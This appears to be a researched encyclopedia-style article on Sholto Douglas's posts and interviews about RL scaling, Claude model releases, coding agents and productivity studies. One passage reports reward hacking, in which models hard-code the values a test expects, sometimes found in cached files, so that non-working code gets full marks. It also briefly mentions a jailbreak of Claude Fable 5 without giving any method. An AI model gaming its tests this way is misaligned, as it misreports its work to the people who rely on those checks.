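# Sholto Douglas's posts on X about scaling, reinforcement learning and the pace of AI

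## Who Sholto Douglas is and what survives of his posts

Sholto Douglas is an AI researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He works on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely. He previously worked on Gemini, Google DeepMind's family of models. On X he posts as @_sholtodouglas about new models, coding agents and the speed of AI progress. In his bio there he writes that he is scaling RL and working towards "intelligence too cheap to meter". The phrase echoes a 1954 prediction by Lewis Strauss, then head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, that electricity would become so cheap that nobody would bother to measure household use.

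### From Gemini to Anthropic

By the spring of 2024, Douglas had a strong reputation despite his short time in the field. In *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken* (2024), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced him with a remark by Noam Brown, a researcher known for work on an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy. Brown called Douglas "one of the most important people behind Gemini's success" and said he had a year and a half of experience.

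Some of Douglas's work was on long context, meaning how much text a model can take in at once. He told Patel that Gemini became far better at predicting the next piece of a program when it was given millions of tokens of the surrounding code (a token is a word or part of a word). Developers would normally expect a gain of that size only from a much larger model. In another test, the team gave the model material on a human language that it previously could not translate at all. Douglas said it learned the language from that material better than a human expert could in a couple of months.

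PrometheusRoot's online directory entry *Sholto Douglas* also credits him with work on PaLM, Google's 2022 large language model, and on the systems that trained and ran Gemini. The entry gives no sources for this, and its figure of three years on Gemini is hard to reconcile with Brown's count, by which Douglas entered the field around autumn 2022.

Douglas moved from Google to Anthropic sometime between December 2024 and May 2025. He was still posting about Gemini as a Google employee in December, and on 22 May Patel published a second interview that introduced him as an Anthropic researcher scaling RL. PrometheusRoot gives only the year, 2025, and cites no announcement by Douglas himself.

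PrometheusRoot lists Douglas as a "Member of Technical Staff", a title Anthropic gives to many of its researchers and engineers, while some press coverage calls him a head of technology. The first title is safer to rely on. He posts as a staff researcher, and that role does not make his posts company policy.

### Four terms

A post on X leaves little room for definitions, and Douglas writes largely for people who know the field. Four words matter throughout.

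*Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Trenton Bricken, a colleague who joined Douglas for both interviews, described the procedure to Patel for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model gives each token a probability, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This is usually expressed mathematically as lowering −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. The value of −log p is about 4.6 when p is 0.01 and about 0.7 when p is 0.5. Every token in the text supplies a correction, so the model learns something even from a poor guess.

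*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. People in the industry also use the word for the chips that do the calculating. A common estimate for pretraining is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of training text, so doubling both the number of parameters and the amount of text takes four times the compute. Douglas told Patel that training compute is "a decent proxy" for how much new knowledge or ability the training adds.

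*Scaling* means increasing compute, data or model size in the expectation that performance will improve predictably. What developers scale has changed since the account began. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that scaling pretraining later made markedly little progress. OpenAI scaled pretraining by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, then quietly retired the model. Developers turned instead to training existing models further with large amounts of RL. Praise for "scaling" could therefore refer to pretraining in one year and RL in another, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

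A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Douglas was critical of the usual ones in 2024. He told Patel that most academic tests set single problems, and that even SWE-bench, which draws its tasks from real reports of software faults, consisted of work that takes less than an hour. He wanted tests that sort work into minutes, hours and days and measure how often a model can complete one step after another. Such tests matter because errors compound. If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, it gets through ten in a row only about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it gets through all ten about 90% of the time. A modest rise in a benchmark score can therefore accompany a large change in usefulness, and a model with a high score can still fail at most long jobs.

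### What he can see and what he stands to gain

Douglas has access to models and results that outsiders do not, sometimes well before their release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, is dated 7 April 2026. In *joanv's shortform*, the forum user joanv pointed to a sentence in it saying that internal use of an early version began on 24 February. Some people inside the company therefore had the model six weeks before its public announcement, and in April Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. A model of the same class for general use, Claude Fable 5, followed on 9 June, fifteen weeks after internal use began (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Douglas was probably among the early users because he trains such models, but this is an inference from his job.

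This kind of access makes a statement more informative but harder to check. In late May 2026, Douglas said that Mythos had solved Erdős problem 90, a math problem that OpenAI had already solved, and that Mythos's proof was simpler. Most readers couldn't give the model the problem themselves at that point, so they had to wait for the proof or take his word.

Confidentiality also limits what he says. When Patel asked in 2024 how companies such as Google could afford models that take in a million tokens, Douglas, who worked on this at Google, replied, "who knows what Google is doing for its long context game?" A year later, at Anthropic, he said he could not really talk about how developers divide their money between computing power and people who design rewards for the models. A gap in his posts is therefore weak evidence that nothing was happening, because the missing subject may be the one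 he knew most about.

PrometheusRoot calls his posts and interviews "the closest thing the public has to ground-truth commentary" on how the leading laboratories think, because he has worked inside two of them. That is a fair argument about his knowledge, but it does not address his interest in the outcome, and the sums involved are very large. Huxiu's *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026), a Chinese-language article built around a podcast with Douglas and his colleague Nicholas Marwell, reports that Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of more than $8 billion. It also reports that the company had signed long-term commitments of at least $518 billion for cloud services, computing power and infrastructure, more than a hundred times that year's revenue. That ratio may overstate the risk, since revenue had grown about twelvefold in the year, but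 the commitments will pay off only if better models keep finding buyers. Marwell argues that each further unit of intelligence may create exponentially more economic value than the one before.

When Douglas writes that scaling works, he supports the central commercial argument of his employer, Anthropic. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a passage in which Anthropic itself presents its "compute multipliers", improvements that get more out of the same amount of compute, as a competitive advantage that others will find hard to copy. The company expects Claude to eventually discover such improvements without help.

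He may also have a personal financial stake. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that shares in a fast-growing private laboratory can be worth more to a researcher weighing job offers than a comfortable salary at a large, established company. From this we can only guess that Douglas holds Anthropic shares, and we can't estimate their value. Anthropic has since gone public, and the Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, 19 November 2026. If he holds shares, their price now moves with public opinion of the company.

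His public appearances also coincide to some extent with Anthropic's product releases. In the MAD Podcast's *Sonnet 4.5 & the AI Plateau Myth* (2025), he explains the advances behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the episode description calls the world's leading coding model. PrometheusRoot lists other episodes with Claude 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in their titles. Hosts want guests when there is news, which could explain the pattern without any instruction from Anthropic, but the public still hears from him most when the company has a new product to sell.

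This affects how much weight each kind of statement deserves, though it doesn't make any of them false. He praised Gemini and then Claude as he changed employers, so a reader should discount that praise. His belief that larger training runs bring better models also survived the move, which counts for a little more, although both companies profit from the belief. The most useful remarks are his admissions that he had been wrong, because someone who was only advertising would have no reason to volunteer them. In 2024 he thought unreliability over many steps was holding agents back. In May 2025 he told Patel that this was "in retrospect, probably not what's limiting them", and blamed a lack of context and the difficulty of loosely defined tasks instead. He admitted in the same conversation that he had expected models to be a little better at operating a computer by then.

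### The account and its archives

In June 2026 the news aggregator Digg counted 44.9K followers for the account and sorted 175 of its recent posts by topic:

| Topic | Share |
|---|---|
| AI scaling | 31.5% |
| Claude | 17.2% |
| Evaluations | 12.9% |
| AGI timelines | 11.3% |
| Compute hardware | 8.4% |
| Robotics | 8.4% |

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A program classified the posts, and the figures deserve some caution. None of the shares corresponds to a whole number of posts out of 175 (12.9%, for example, would be 22.6 posts), so the program probably divides posts among several topics or gives them different weights. The categories also overlap, since a post about a new Claude model's test results could belong under Claude, evaluations or scaling. The table is reliable enough to show that scaling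 was the largest subject and that posts about Claude by name were a minority, but it is too imprecise for finer comparisons and covers only part of 2026.

Two collections let readers see the posts without searching X. Texxr, an archive of posts, has 13 entries for Douglas up to March 2026, ten of them distinct. Each was included because it accompanied a news story. Digg covers posts from 2026 and groups them with replies, so it is the better place to look for disagreement.

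The ten posts are a small and non-random sample from an account with 175 recent posts alone. News coverage clusters around product launches, so a collection of posts that accompanied the news will make any researcher look like a commentator on launches. Most of what Douglas posted at other times is missing, as are most of his replies to other people, where a researcher is more likely to qualify a claim or concede a point. Posts he deleted before anyone copied them left no trace. The total number of his predictions is therefore unknown, and nobody can work out from these archives how often they came true.

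A post that accompanied a story on the day it ran was selected before anyone knew how the post's prediction would turn out. So although Texxr's ten posts are biased towards news, there is no reason to think they are biased towards predictions that came true.

View counts need similar care. A view on X means that the post appeared on someone's screen, so critics add as much to the total as admirers do, and a widely shared rebuttal can send thousands of new readers to the original. A high count shows that a post attracted attention, but not whether readers agreed with it. Replies are better evidence of what people thought, though people who reply are seldom typical of readers.

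Douglas's earliest relevant posts are about Gemini and date from December 2024, when he was still at Google. In 2025 and 2026, while at Anthropic, he posted about Claude's releases, coding agents, and whether the gains in coding will spread to other work and to AI research.

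## Reasoning models and the scaling of reinforcement learning

On 20 December 2024 Douglas, still at Google, posted twice about Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model that Google had just released. Reasoning models are language models that have learned, mostly through RL, to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In one post he called the release "incredible algorithmic progress on test time compute". In the other he looked ahead to what would be possible in three months.

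Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token it writes, so writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as much computation as writing 100. By "algorithmic" Douglas presumably meant that Google had found a training method that lets a model use the extra tokens well. The phrase contains no measurement, and an employee's praise in launch week is weak evidence of how large the advance was. His optimism about the next three months proved better founded, as Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger reasoning model, on 25 March 2025.

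There are no known critical replies to either post, and no known posts by Douglas about R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. He made his fullest argument for RL in his May 2025 interview with Patel. The critics discussed below disputed the same view but did not address him.

### How a model learns from checkable answers

Douglas told Patel that the biggest change of the previous year was that RL in language models "has finally worked". He meant RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program computes the score. Earlier RL relied on people comparing pairs of answers, which brought models closer to what people liked. But Douglas considered people poor judges of which answer is better; for example, they tend to favour longer ones.

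To train on a maths problem with a known answer, the model first writes several separate attempts at it. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, describes this step in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. If only one of four attempts reaches the right answer, the program scores them 1, 0, 0 and 0, for a mean of 0.25. Subtracting the mean from each score leaves +0.75 for the correct attempt and −0.25 for each of the others. Training then makes the tokens of the correct attempt more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and the tokens of each wrong attempt less likely, with a weight of 0.25. The model repeats this procedure on other problems many thousands of times.

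GRPO also divides each weight by the standard deviation of the scores, about 0.43 here, which turns the weights into +1.73 and −0.58. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared this method with two alternatives, one of which leaves out the division, and all three performed about equally well.

Nobody has to show the model how to reason. If attempts that check their own steps reach the right answer more often, training makes checking more common. But the signal is cruder than in pretraining, which supplies a correction at every token. Reinforcement learning gives a single score to an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens, so a faulty step in a solution that happens to end correctly also becomes more likely.

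The model also learns nothing when all its attempts get the same score, because every weight is then zero. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, four attempts will all fail about 96% of the time, and sixteen will all fail about 85% of the time. Douglas likewise told Patel that a model has to succeed sometimes in order to learn. Language models have an advantage over the game-playing systems of the 2010s because pretraining has already taught them enough to solve some of the problems. The earlier systems went through long periods of little improvement at the start, while they learned the basics.

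Douglas's examples of clean rewards were correct answers to maths problems and code that passes its tests. A great essay has no equivalent check. He therefore thought AI was more likely to help win a Nobel Prize than to write a Pulitzer-winning novel, since more of the work behind a Nobel Prize can be verified along the way. He also admitted that models cheat on the clean rewards. If a model can find the values a test expects, sometimes by looking in cached files, it may write them straight into its code, and a solution that doesn't work then gets full marks.

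### Why Douglas expected RL to go much further

His main argument in May 2025 was about how little computing power developers had put into RL. Patel recalled a blog post in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had put RL spending at "only" $1 million "or something", while base models cost hundreds of millions. Patel was speaking from memory, so these figures are rough. SemiAnalysis likewise wrote in June 2025 that laboratories generally spent little on RL compared with pretraining. Khatri and colleagues put the RL compute for R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek's model, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

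Patel asked why Anthropic was not already spending more. Douglas said developers wanted to be sure of the algorithm before paying for a very large run. He compared the decision to launching a space mission, where a ship that leaves later with better engines may arrive first. RL also lets developers add compute in stages, whereas a mistake halfway through pretraining can ruin the whole run. He pointed to OpenAI, which had used ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1, and said that everyone else was scaling up too.

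He was right about the spending. In July 2025, two months after the interview, xAI presented a chart suggesting that it had used about as much compute on RL for its Grok 4 model as on pretraining. But low spending on RL only shows that there is room to spend more, not how much models would improve as a result. Most of the later dispute is about the size of that improvement.

Patel also raised a paper from Tsinghua University whose results suggested that RL adds no new abilities. Given enough tries, a base model (one that has had only pretraining) could answer as many questions as the reasoning model made from it. RL might just make the model choose its good answers more often. Douglas replied that the experiments had probably used far less compute for RL than had gone into the base models. He added that DeepMind's systems for Go and chess had learned to play beyond human level from rewards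 alone, so nothing in the method prevents it from teaching something new. But he acknowledged that when a system plays a game against itself, one side always wins, so there is always a reward to learn from, which most useful work doesn't guarantee.

### Ord's objection: the gains get expensive

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord credits RL with dramatically improving the new models at hard maths problems and software work. Ord's objection, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, concerns how much compute the next improvements will take.

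The main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. They plot scores on the AIME, a difficult American school maths competition, against compute on a logarithmic scale. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so the line was about half as steep. The same gain therefore takes twice as many tenfold increases in RL compute, which means that matching 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more RL compute.

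Ord checked this against later models. In a chart from the o3 launch, the score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold over the training of o1 and o3. With about ten times the RL of o1, o3 reached the same scores using about a third of the tokens. This fits, since the square root of ten is a little over three. GPT-5 showed a similar saving over o3, but that comparison is weaker evidence because OpenAI has not said how much RL it used for GPT-5.

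Early gains were cheap because RL compute started from almost nothing. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by almost ten. Ord expected perhaps one or two more cheap jumps beyond GPT-5. Further gains would then have to come mainly from longer answers, which the developer pays for every time someone uses the model. In one early comparison, between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 and the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7, most of the improvement depended on chains of reasoning that were about thirty times longer.

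All of this rests on little data. The charts come from one company, and the RL curves from a single kind of test. Successive models also differ in more than their RL, so comparing o1 with o3 can't isolate the effect of RL. Other laboratories keep their training curves confidential, but their models are about as good as OpenAI's, so Ord infers that they are doing no better.

One reply is that RL improves results at a fixed token budget, so a user gets a better answer for the same money. Ord's own figures imply this, because if o3 needs a third of the tokens to match o1, it also does better when both models write the same number. A rough calculation suggests when the saving in tokens justifies more spending on RL. Suppose a company has spent an amount R on RL and spends D on answering questions. Ten times the RL costs 9R more and saves two thirds of D, so the company comes out ahead when D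 is more than 13.5 times R. That threshold is about 14% of the cost of pretraining if R is 1% of that cost, and 13.5 times the cost of pretraining if R equals it. The calculation holds the number of questions constant and ignores the value of better answers, but it supports Ord's point that scaling RL becomes less worthwhile as the amount already spent on it grows.

Defenders of RL also argue that it raises the highest score a model can reach, no matter how long the model works. A weaker model might never solve certain problems, even with a hundred times the tokens, and a comparison of slopes would not show this.

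Others point out that a developer can let a model reason at great length, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train the next model to reach them more directly. The developer then needs the long reasoning only once, instead of at every use. This works best on tasks where a program can check the solutions, and RL already does well on those tasks. Experiments are needed to measure how much of the benefit remains after the reasoning is shortened, since this can't be determined from Ord's charts.

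### What the measurements show

Khatri and colleagues, a team drawn largely from Meta and several universities, tested whether developers can predict the results of RL before paying for them. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one hour on one AI chip each), mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters learning to solve maths problems. They scored it on 1,000 problems kept out of training and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

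R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after an amount C of RL compute. R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.7 and B = 1, the score is 0.45 at Cmid, 0.65 at ten times that compute and 0.70 at a hundred times. The first tenfold increase adds 0.20 and the next about 0.04.

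Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of their longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, and correctly predicted the second half. They also found that different training methods have different ceilings. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better in small runs did worse in large ones. These results support Douglas's argument for getting the algorithm right before spending heavily.

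The same curve describes one model on one set of training problems, and the gains there run out. This contradicts a simpler reading of his view, that more RL compute is always enough. A developer who wants to go further needs a better method, new problems or a stronger starting model. A larger model in the study overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth as much RL compute. Ord takes his straight lines to be the middle of an S-shaped curve. The steepness there depends on B and on the distance to the ceiling, both of which vary with the method. The half-as-steep line for o1 therefore measures OpenAI's methods at the time, and better methods could change it.

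Predictions are less reliable outside maths. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law in which every tenfold increase in compute improves performance by the same amount. Both fit the observed data closely, and in maths they reliably predicted results at up to twice the compute in that data. In coding and planning, the predictions varied more because training was noisier. A doubling is also small compared with the increases of ten or a hundred times that developers are discussing.

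None of this settles how to divide a budget between pretraining and RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the question in chess, where they could repeat the whole process many times. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on the moves of human games, then taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. In the RL stage, the models solved chess puzzles and received a reward of 1 only if they found every move of the solution. The main analysis covers 36 runs with different amounts of pretraining and RL.

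From these runs Shen and colleagues derived a joint law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ Cref)

L is the model's average prediction error after pretraining, N is its number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C is the RL compute and Cref is a fixed reference amount of compute. A lower L gives a higher score after RL. The term g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and it grows mainly with T. Better pretraining therefore raises the score and increases the gain from later RL.

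The best share of total compute for RL rose with the budget, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. It also rose with model size, from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million, according to the fitted law. This supports Douglas's expectation that developers would move compute towards RL, but not the idea that RL can replace pretraining. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, extra RL did not make up for poor pretraining.

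The chess models are also relevant to the Tsinghua result. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes promoted a correct move that the model had given less than a 5% chance into its top three choices, which fits Douglas's view that RL can do more than strengthen existing preferences. But RL also made wrong moves more likely, and in the larger models, the share of puzzles solved at least once in sixteen tries hardly rose and occasionally fell. Douglas had suggested that the Tsinghua experiments used too little RL compute. The chess models showed a similar pattern even when RL used a substantial part of the compute budget, so a shortage of compute is probably not the whole explanation.

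There is good reason to doubt that these percentages carry over to commercial models. The chess models use a vocabulary of 81 tokens, and the program can check every move exactly. When Shen and colleagues left out all runs of one size and predicted them from the rest, the typical error was 0.013 to 0.017 for the three smaller sizes but 0.048 for the largest. Their RL runs used at most about 10²⁰ operations, while Ord puts the pretraining of leading models at around 10²⁵. In a check on a 1-billion-parameter language model learning maths, longer pretraining was also followed by faster gains from RL, but the check did not test how best to divide compute.

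For the largest models, outsiders have to rely on test scores over time. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, pointed out in November 2026 that the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI's reasoning models drove that change. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale RL took longer to produce gains there. If so, the work Douglas described in May 2025 produced a clear acceleration within about a year. Many people credit coding agents for Anthropic's speed-up instead, and the index can't be used to tell which explanation is right. It can't be used to test Ord's argument either, because scores rise whether a model has become more capable at the same cost or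 is using more tokens on each answer.

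## Claude releases and coding agents

Coding agents read files, write code, run it and correct it over many steps with little supervision. They do well partly because RL works best on tasks that a program can check. Douglas uses Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and bases several of his posts on what he and his colleagues have seen it do.

### An apology for worse answers

On 18 September 2025 Douglas apologised to Claude's users: "We're sorry - and we'll do better". The day before, Anthropic had published a technical account of three bugs that had made some of Claude's answers worse since early August. Some users had accused the company of weakening its models on purpose to save computing power. Anthropic replied that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load (quoted by Willison in *Anthropic*).

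One bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. By Anthropic's account, it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a change in how the company distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another bug, a faulty setting on servers with Google's chips, occasionally made the wrong tokens very probable, so an English answer might include a few Thai characters or a program an obvious syntax error. The last bug was in a compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for a chip. It sometimes made the step that finds the most probable next tokens return the wrong ones.

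Even an error rate this low can affect many people. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a user who sent 50 requests would have a 33% chance of having at least one misrouted. In practice, follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. Other faults were brief. An earlier one affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*).

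Outsiders can't fully check Anthropic's denial, but the technical detail makes it more believable. Sending ordinary requests to servers meant for very long ones would also be a strange way to save money. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that commenters focused on how hard it is to run the same models on three hardware platforms. Some paying customers were annoyed that Anthropic offered no credits.

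Anthropic also admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Its own tests had missed much of what users were complaining about. Staff who work with Claude every day can therefore misjudge how well it works for everyone else, which is a reason to be cautious about the posts that followed.

### Opus 4.5 and the hiring exam

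Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. Douglas wrote that some of the company's best engineers were reaching an "interventions only" phase. He seems to have meant that they let the agent write the code and stepped in only when it went wrong, like a safety driver in a self-driving car. His evidence was stories colleagues had told each other about difficult bugs the model had found and changes it had made almost alone. He didn't say how many engineers had reached this phase or how often they had to step in.

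A month later, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that in thirty days he had landed 259 pull requests (proposed changes that are reviewed before they enter a program), or more than eight a day, and that Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had written every line (quoted in Willison, 2025). The changes added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000, so the program grew by only about 2,000 lines. Rewriting old code can be very useful, but these totals don't show how useful this rewriting was. Cherny also knows the tool better than almost anyone, so his results are a poor guide to what an ordinary developer would get.

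Douglas wrote 10% of his code by hand with Opus 4.5 and none with Opus 4.6, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic's Sholto Douglas on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), a summary of an interview he gave on 5 February. He still had to switch between several copies of Claude, guiding each one and keeping track of the details. He had also spent part of the holidays building a strategy game about data centres and solar panels, and got about 80% of the way before he realised that making a game fun was the hard part.

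Douglas used the phrase "a truly eerie threshold" to describe Opus 4.5's result on the difficult take-home exam that Anthropic gives applicants for its performance engineering team. Anthropic reported that the model had scored higher than any human candidate within the two-hour limit.

Tristan Hume, the Anthropic engineer who designed the exam, explained it in January 2026. Candidates receive a working program for a simulated AI chip and must make it run faster. The score is the number of clock cycles (the chip's smallest unit of time) the program takes, so lower is better. More than 1,000 people had taken the exam. Anthropic let them use AI tools, so earlier models probably helped with some of the human scores.

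Anthropic said in a footnote that the winning result came from a method that runs the model many times and selects from the results. With two hours of this, Opus 4.5 reached 1,579 cycles, beating every human candidate. In an ordinary Claude Code session it reached about 1,790, which roughly matched the best human performance in two hours. The extra attempts therefore cut the cycle count by about 12%. The lower count is relevant to what the model can do for a company, which can run it many times whenever it likes, but the ordinary session is a fairer comparison between one applicant and one run of the model.

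Even a tie with the best of more than 1,000 applicants is remarkable, but speeding up a program suits a model unusually well, because the simulator gives an exact score after every change and the model can try again at once. Anthropic acknowledged that the exam doesn't test collaboration, communication or the instincts people develop over years. It also doesn't test choosing which program is worth speeding up or maintaining it for years afterward. Hume wrote that the fastest human solution, made without a time limit, was still well ahead of anything Claude had produced as of January 2026. Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

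### "2% to 4% in a month. Ludicrous."

In early February 2026, Douglas posted about Claude Code's share of public commits (saved sets of changes to a program) on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. The figure came from *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, a SemiAnalysis piece in which O'Laughlin, Ontiveros and Nanos (2026) wrote that Claude Code wrote 4% of public commits. They expected it to account for more than 20% of daily commits by the end of 2026.

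By default, Claude Code adds a line to each commit message naming Claude as co-author. Anyone can count the public commits that contain this line and divide by the total number of public commits. SemiAnalysis's count almost certainly relies on this line.

Going from 4% to 20% takes about 2.3 doublings. At one doubling a month, Claude Code would have reached 20% in about ten weeks, in the middle of April. It would have passed 100% in late June, so the pace in Douglas's post could not have lasted. The interview that week put the same rise from 2% to 4% at six weeks, and at that pace Claude Code would have reached 20% in the middle of May. SemiAnalysis's forecast would be met by a doubling about every four and a half months.

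O'Laughlin and colleagues said their forecast followed the current trajectory, which describes linear growth better than repeated doubling. If the share gained two percentage points every six weeks, it would reach almost exactly 20% at the end of December. It is fair to call a doubling in four to six weeks "ludicrous", but the accompanying forecast did not assume growth that fast.

According to the website Amplifying, Anthropic also cited SemiAnalysis's 4% figure, describing it as double the previous month's share. Douglas's post, the interview and Anthropic's statement therefore all repeat one estimate and don't confirm it independently. There are no known critical replies to the post. The forecast remains untested because no later count using the same method is known.

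The main objection to such counts is that they measure attribution and volume but not value. Claude Code normally adds its attribution line whether it wrote a whole feature or corrected one comment. Developers can also turn the line off, and commits to private company code don't appear at all, so the true share could be higher or lower than 4%. Someone who commits every ten minutes produces far more commits than someone who commits once a day. Cherny's 497 commits in thirty days would count as much as the work of several less active developers.

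An agent's commits also add to the total. Suppose people make 96 commits for every 4 that Claude Code makes. If people keep making 96, Claude Code has to make 24, six times as many as before, to reach a 20% share. The share can rise this way without Claude Code replacing any human work, because people start small projects they would never have written by hand.

Sales are better evidence that customers find the agent useful, though a company may pay for a tool before it knows how much time the tool saves. Amplifying reports that Claude Code's revenue was running at about $2.5 billion a year by February 2026 and that Anthropic said business subscriptions had quadrupled since the start of the year.

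Douglas said in the interview that a doubling like this is impossible to feel and just looks like a number on a screen. He also compared progress with *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted very fast growth in AI, and said the milestones were arriving roughly as Anthropic expected. Those milestones concerned power and computing capacity, so meeting them is weak evidence about commits.

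### Fable 5 and a codebase that nobody knows in full

Douglas posted about Claude Fable 5 on the day of its release, 9 June 2026. In late September he posted about a tool that visualizes a program's codebase as it changes. No reliable copy of the wording of either post is known, so it is unclear what he claimed or predicted in them. The reactions below were to the model and the company, and no replies to Douglas himself are known.

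Willison (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 for about five and a half hours on launch day, without early access. In *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, he called it "something of a beast", said it was slow and expensive, and reported having trouble finding tasks it couldn't do. This was one experienced developer's first impression, but he doesn't work for Anthropic, and it supports the company's view that the model was a large step forward.

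Anthropic said that Fable 5 performed as well as Claude Mythos 5 but had much stricter safeguards, which sent some requests to a weaker model. AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" over covert limits on Fable 5. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company was backing down by the next day. Three days after the launch, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw the model because of a jailbreak, a way of getting round its safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, objected that everyone already knew experts could jailbreak any model, and expected Fable 5 to return within about two weeks.

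Anthropic's staff may have used a version with fewer restrictions, so their description of the model can be accurate and still not match what a customer gets.

The September post came shortly before a public argument about whether developers still understand the programs they work on. The Claude Code team described how it reviews code now that Claude writes about 90% of the product, and said that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. Douglas did not make that claim himself. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which a single pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. A reviewer also spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

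The team's position is less radical than it sounds, because few people ever understood the whole of a large program. But somebody had usually written each part and could explain it. Engineers who only intervene when something goes wrong have to notice that it has, which is harder in code that no person wrote. A drawing of the codebase can show where an agent has been working, but someone still has to decide whether the changes are right.

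### What controlled studies found

The best-known test of such reports is a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of about five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. When they could, they usually used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

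Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The trial is now out of date as a measurement of AI tools. Opus 4.5 came out months later and could do far more alone, and the developers knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from an assistant. The gap between the developers' impressions and the actual results is still relevant, because Douglas and Cherny were also giving personal impressions of their own work. Neither claimed to have saved a specific amount of time, and an engineer who writes no code by hand may still spend the whole day checking an agent's work.

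METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial took part, along with 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change, but the estimate for the returning developers had moved from a clear slowdown to a probable speed-up.

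METR considered these figures unreliable and thought the real gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made this worse.

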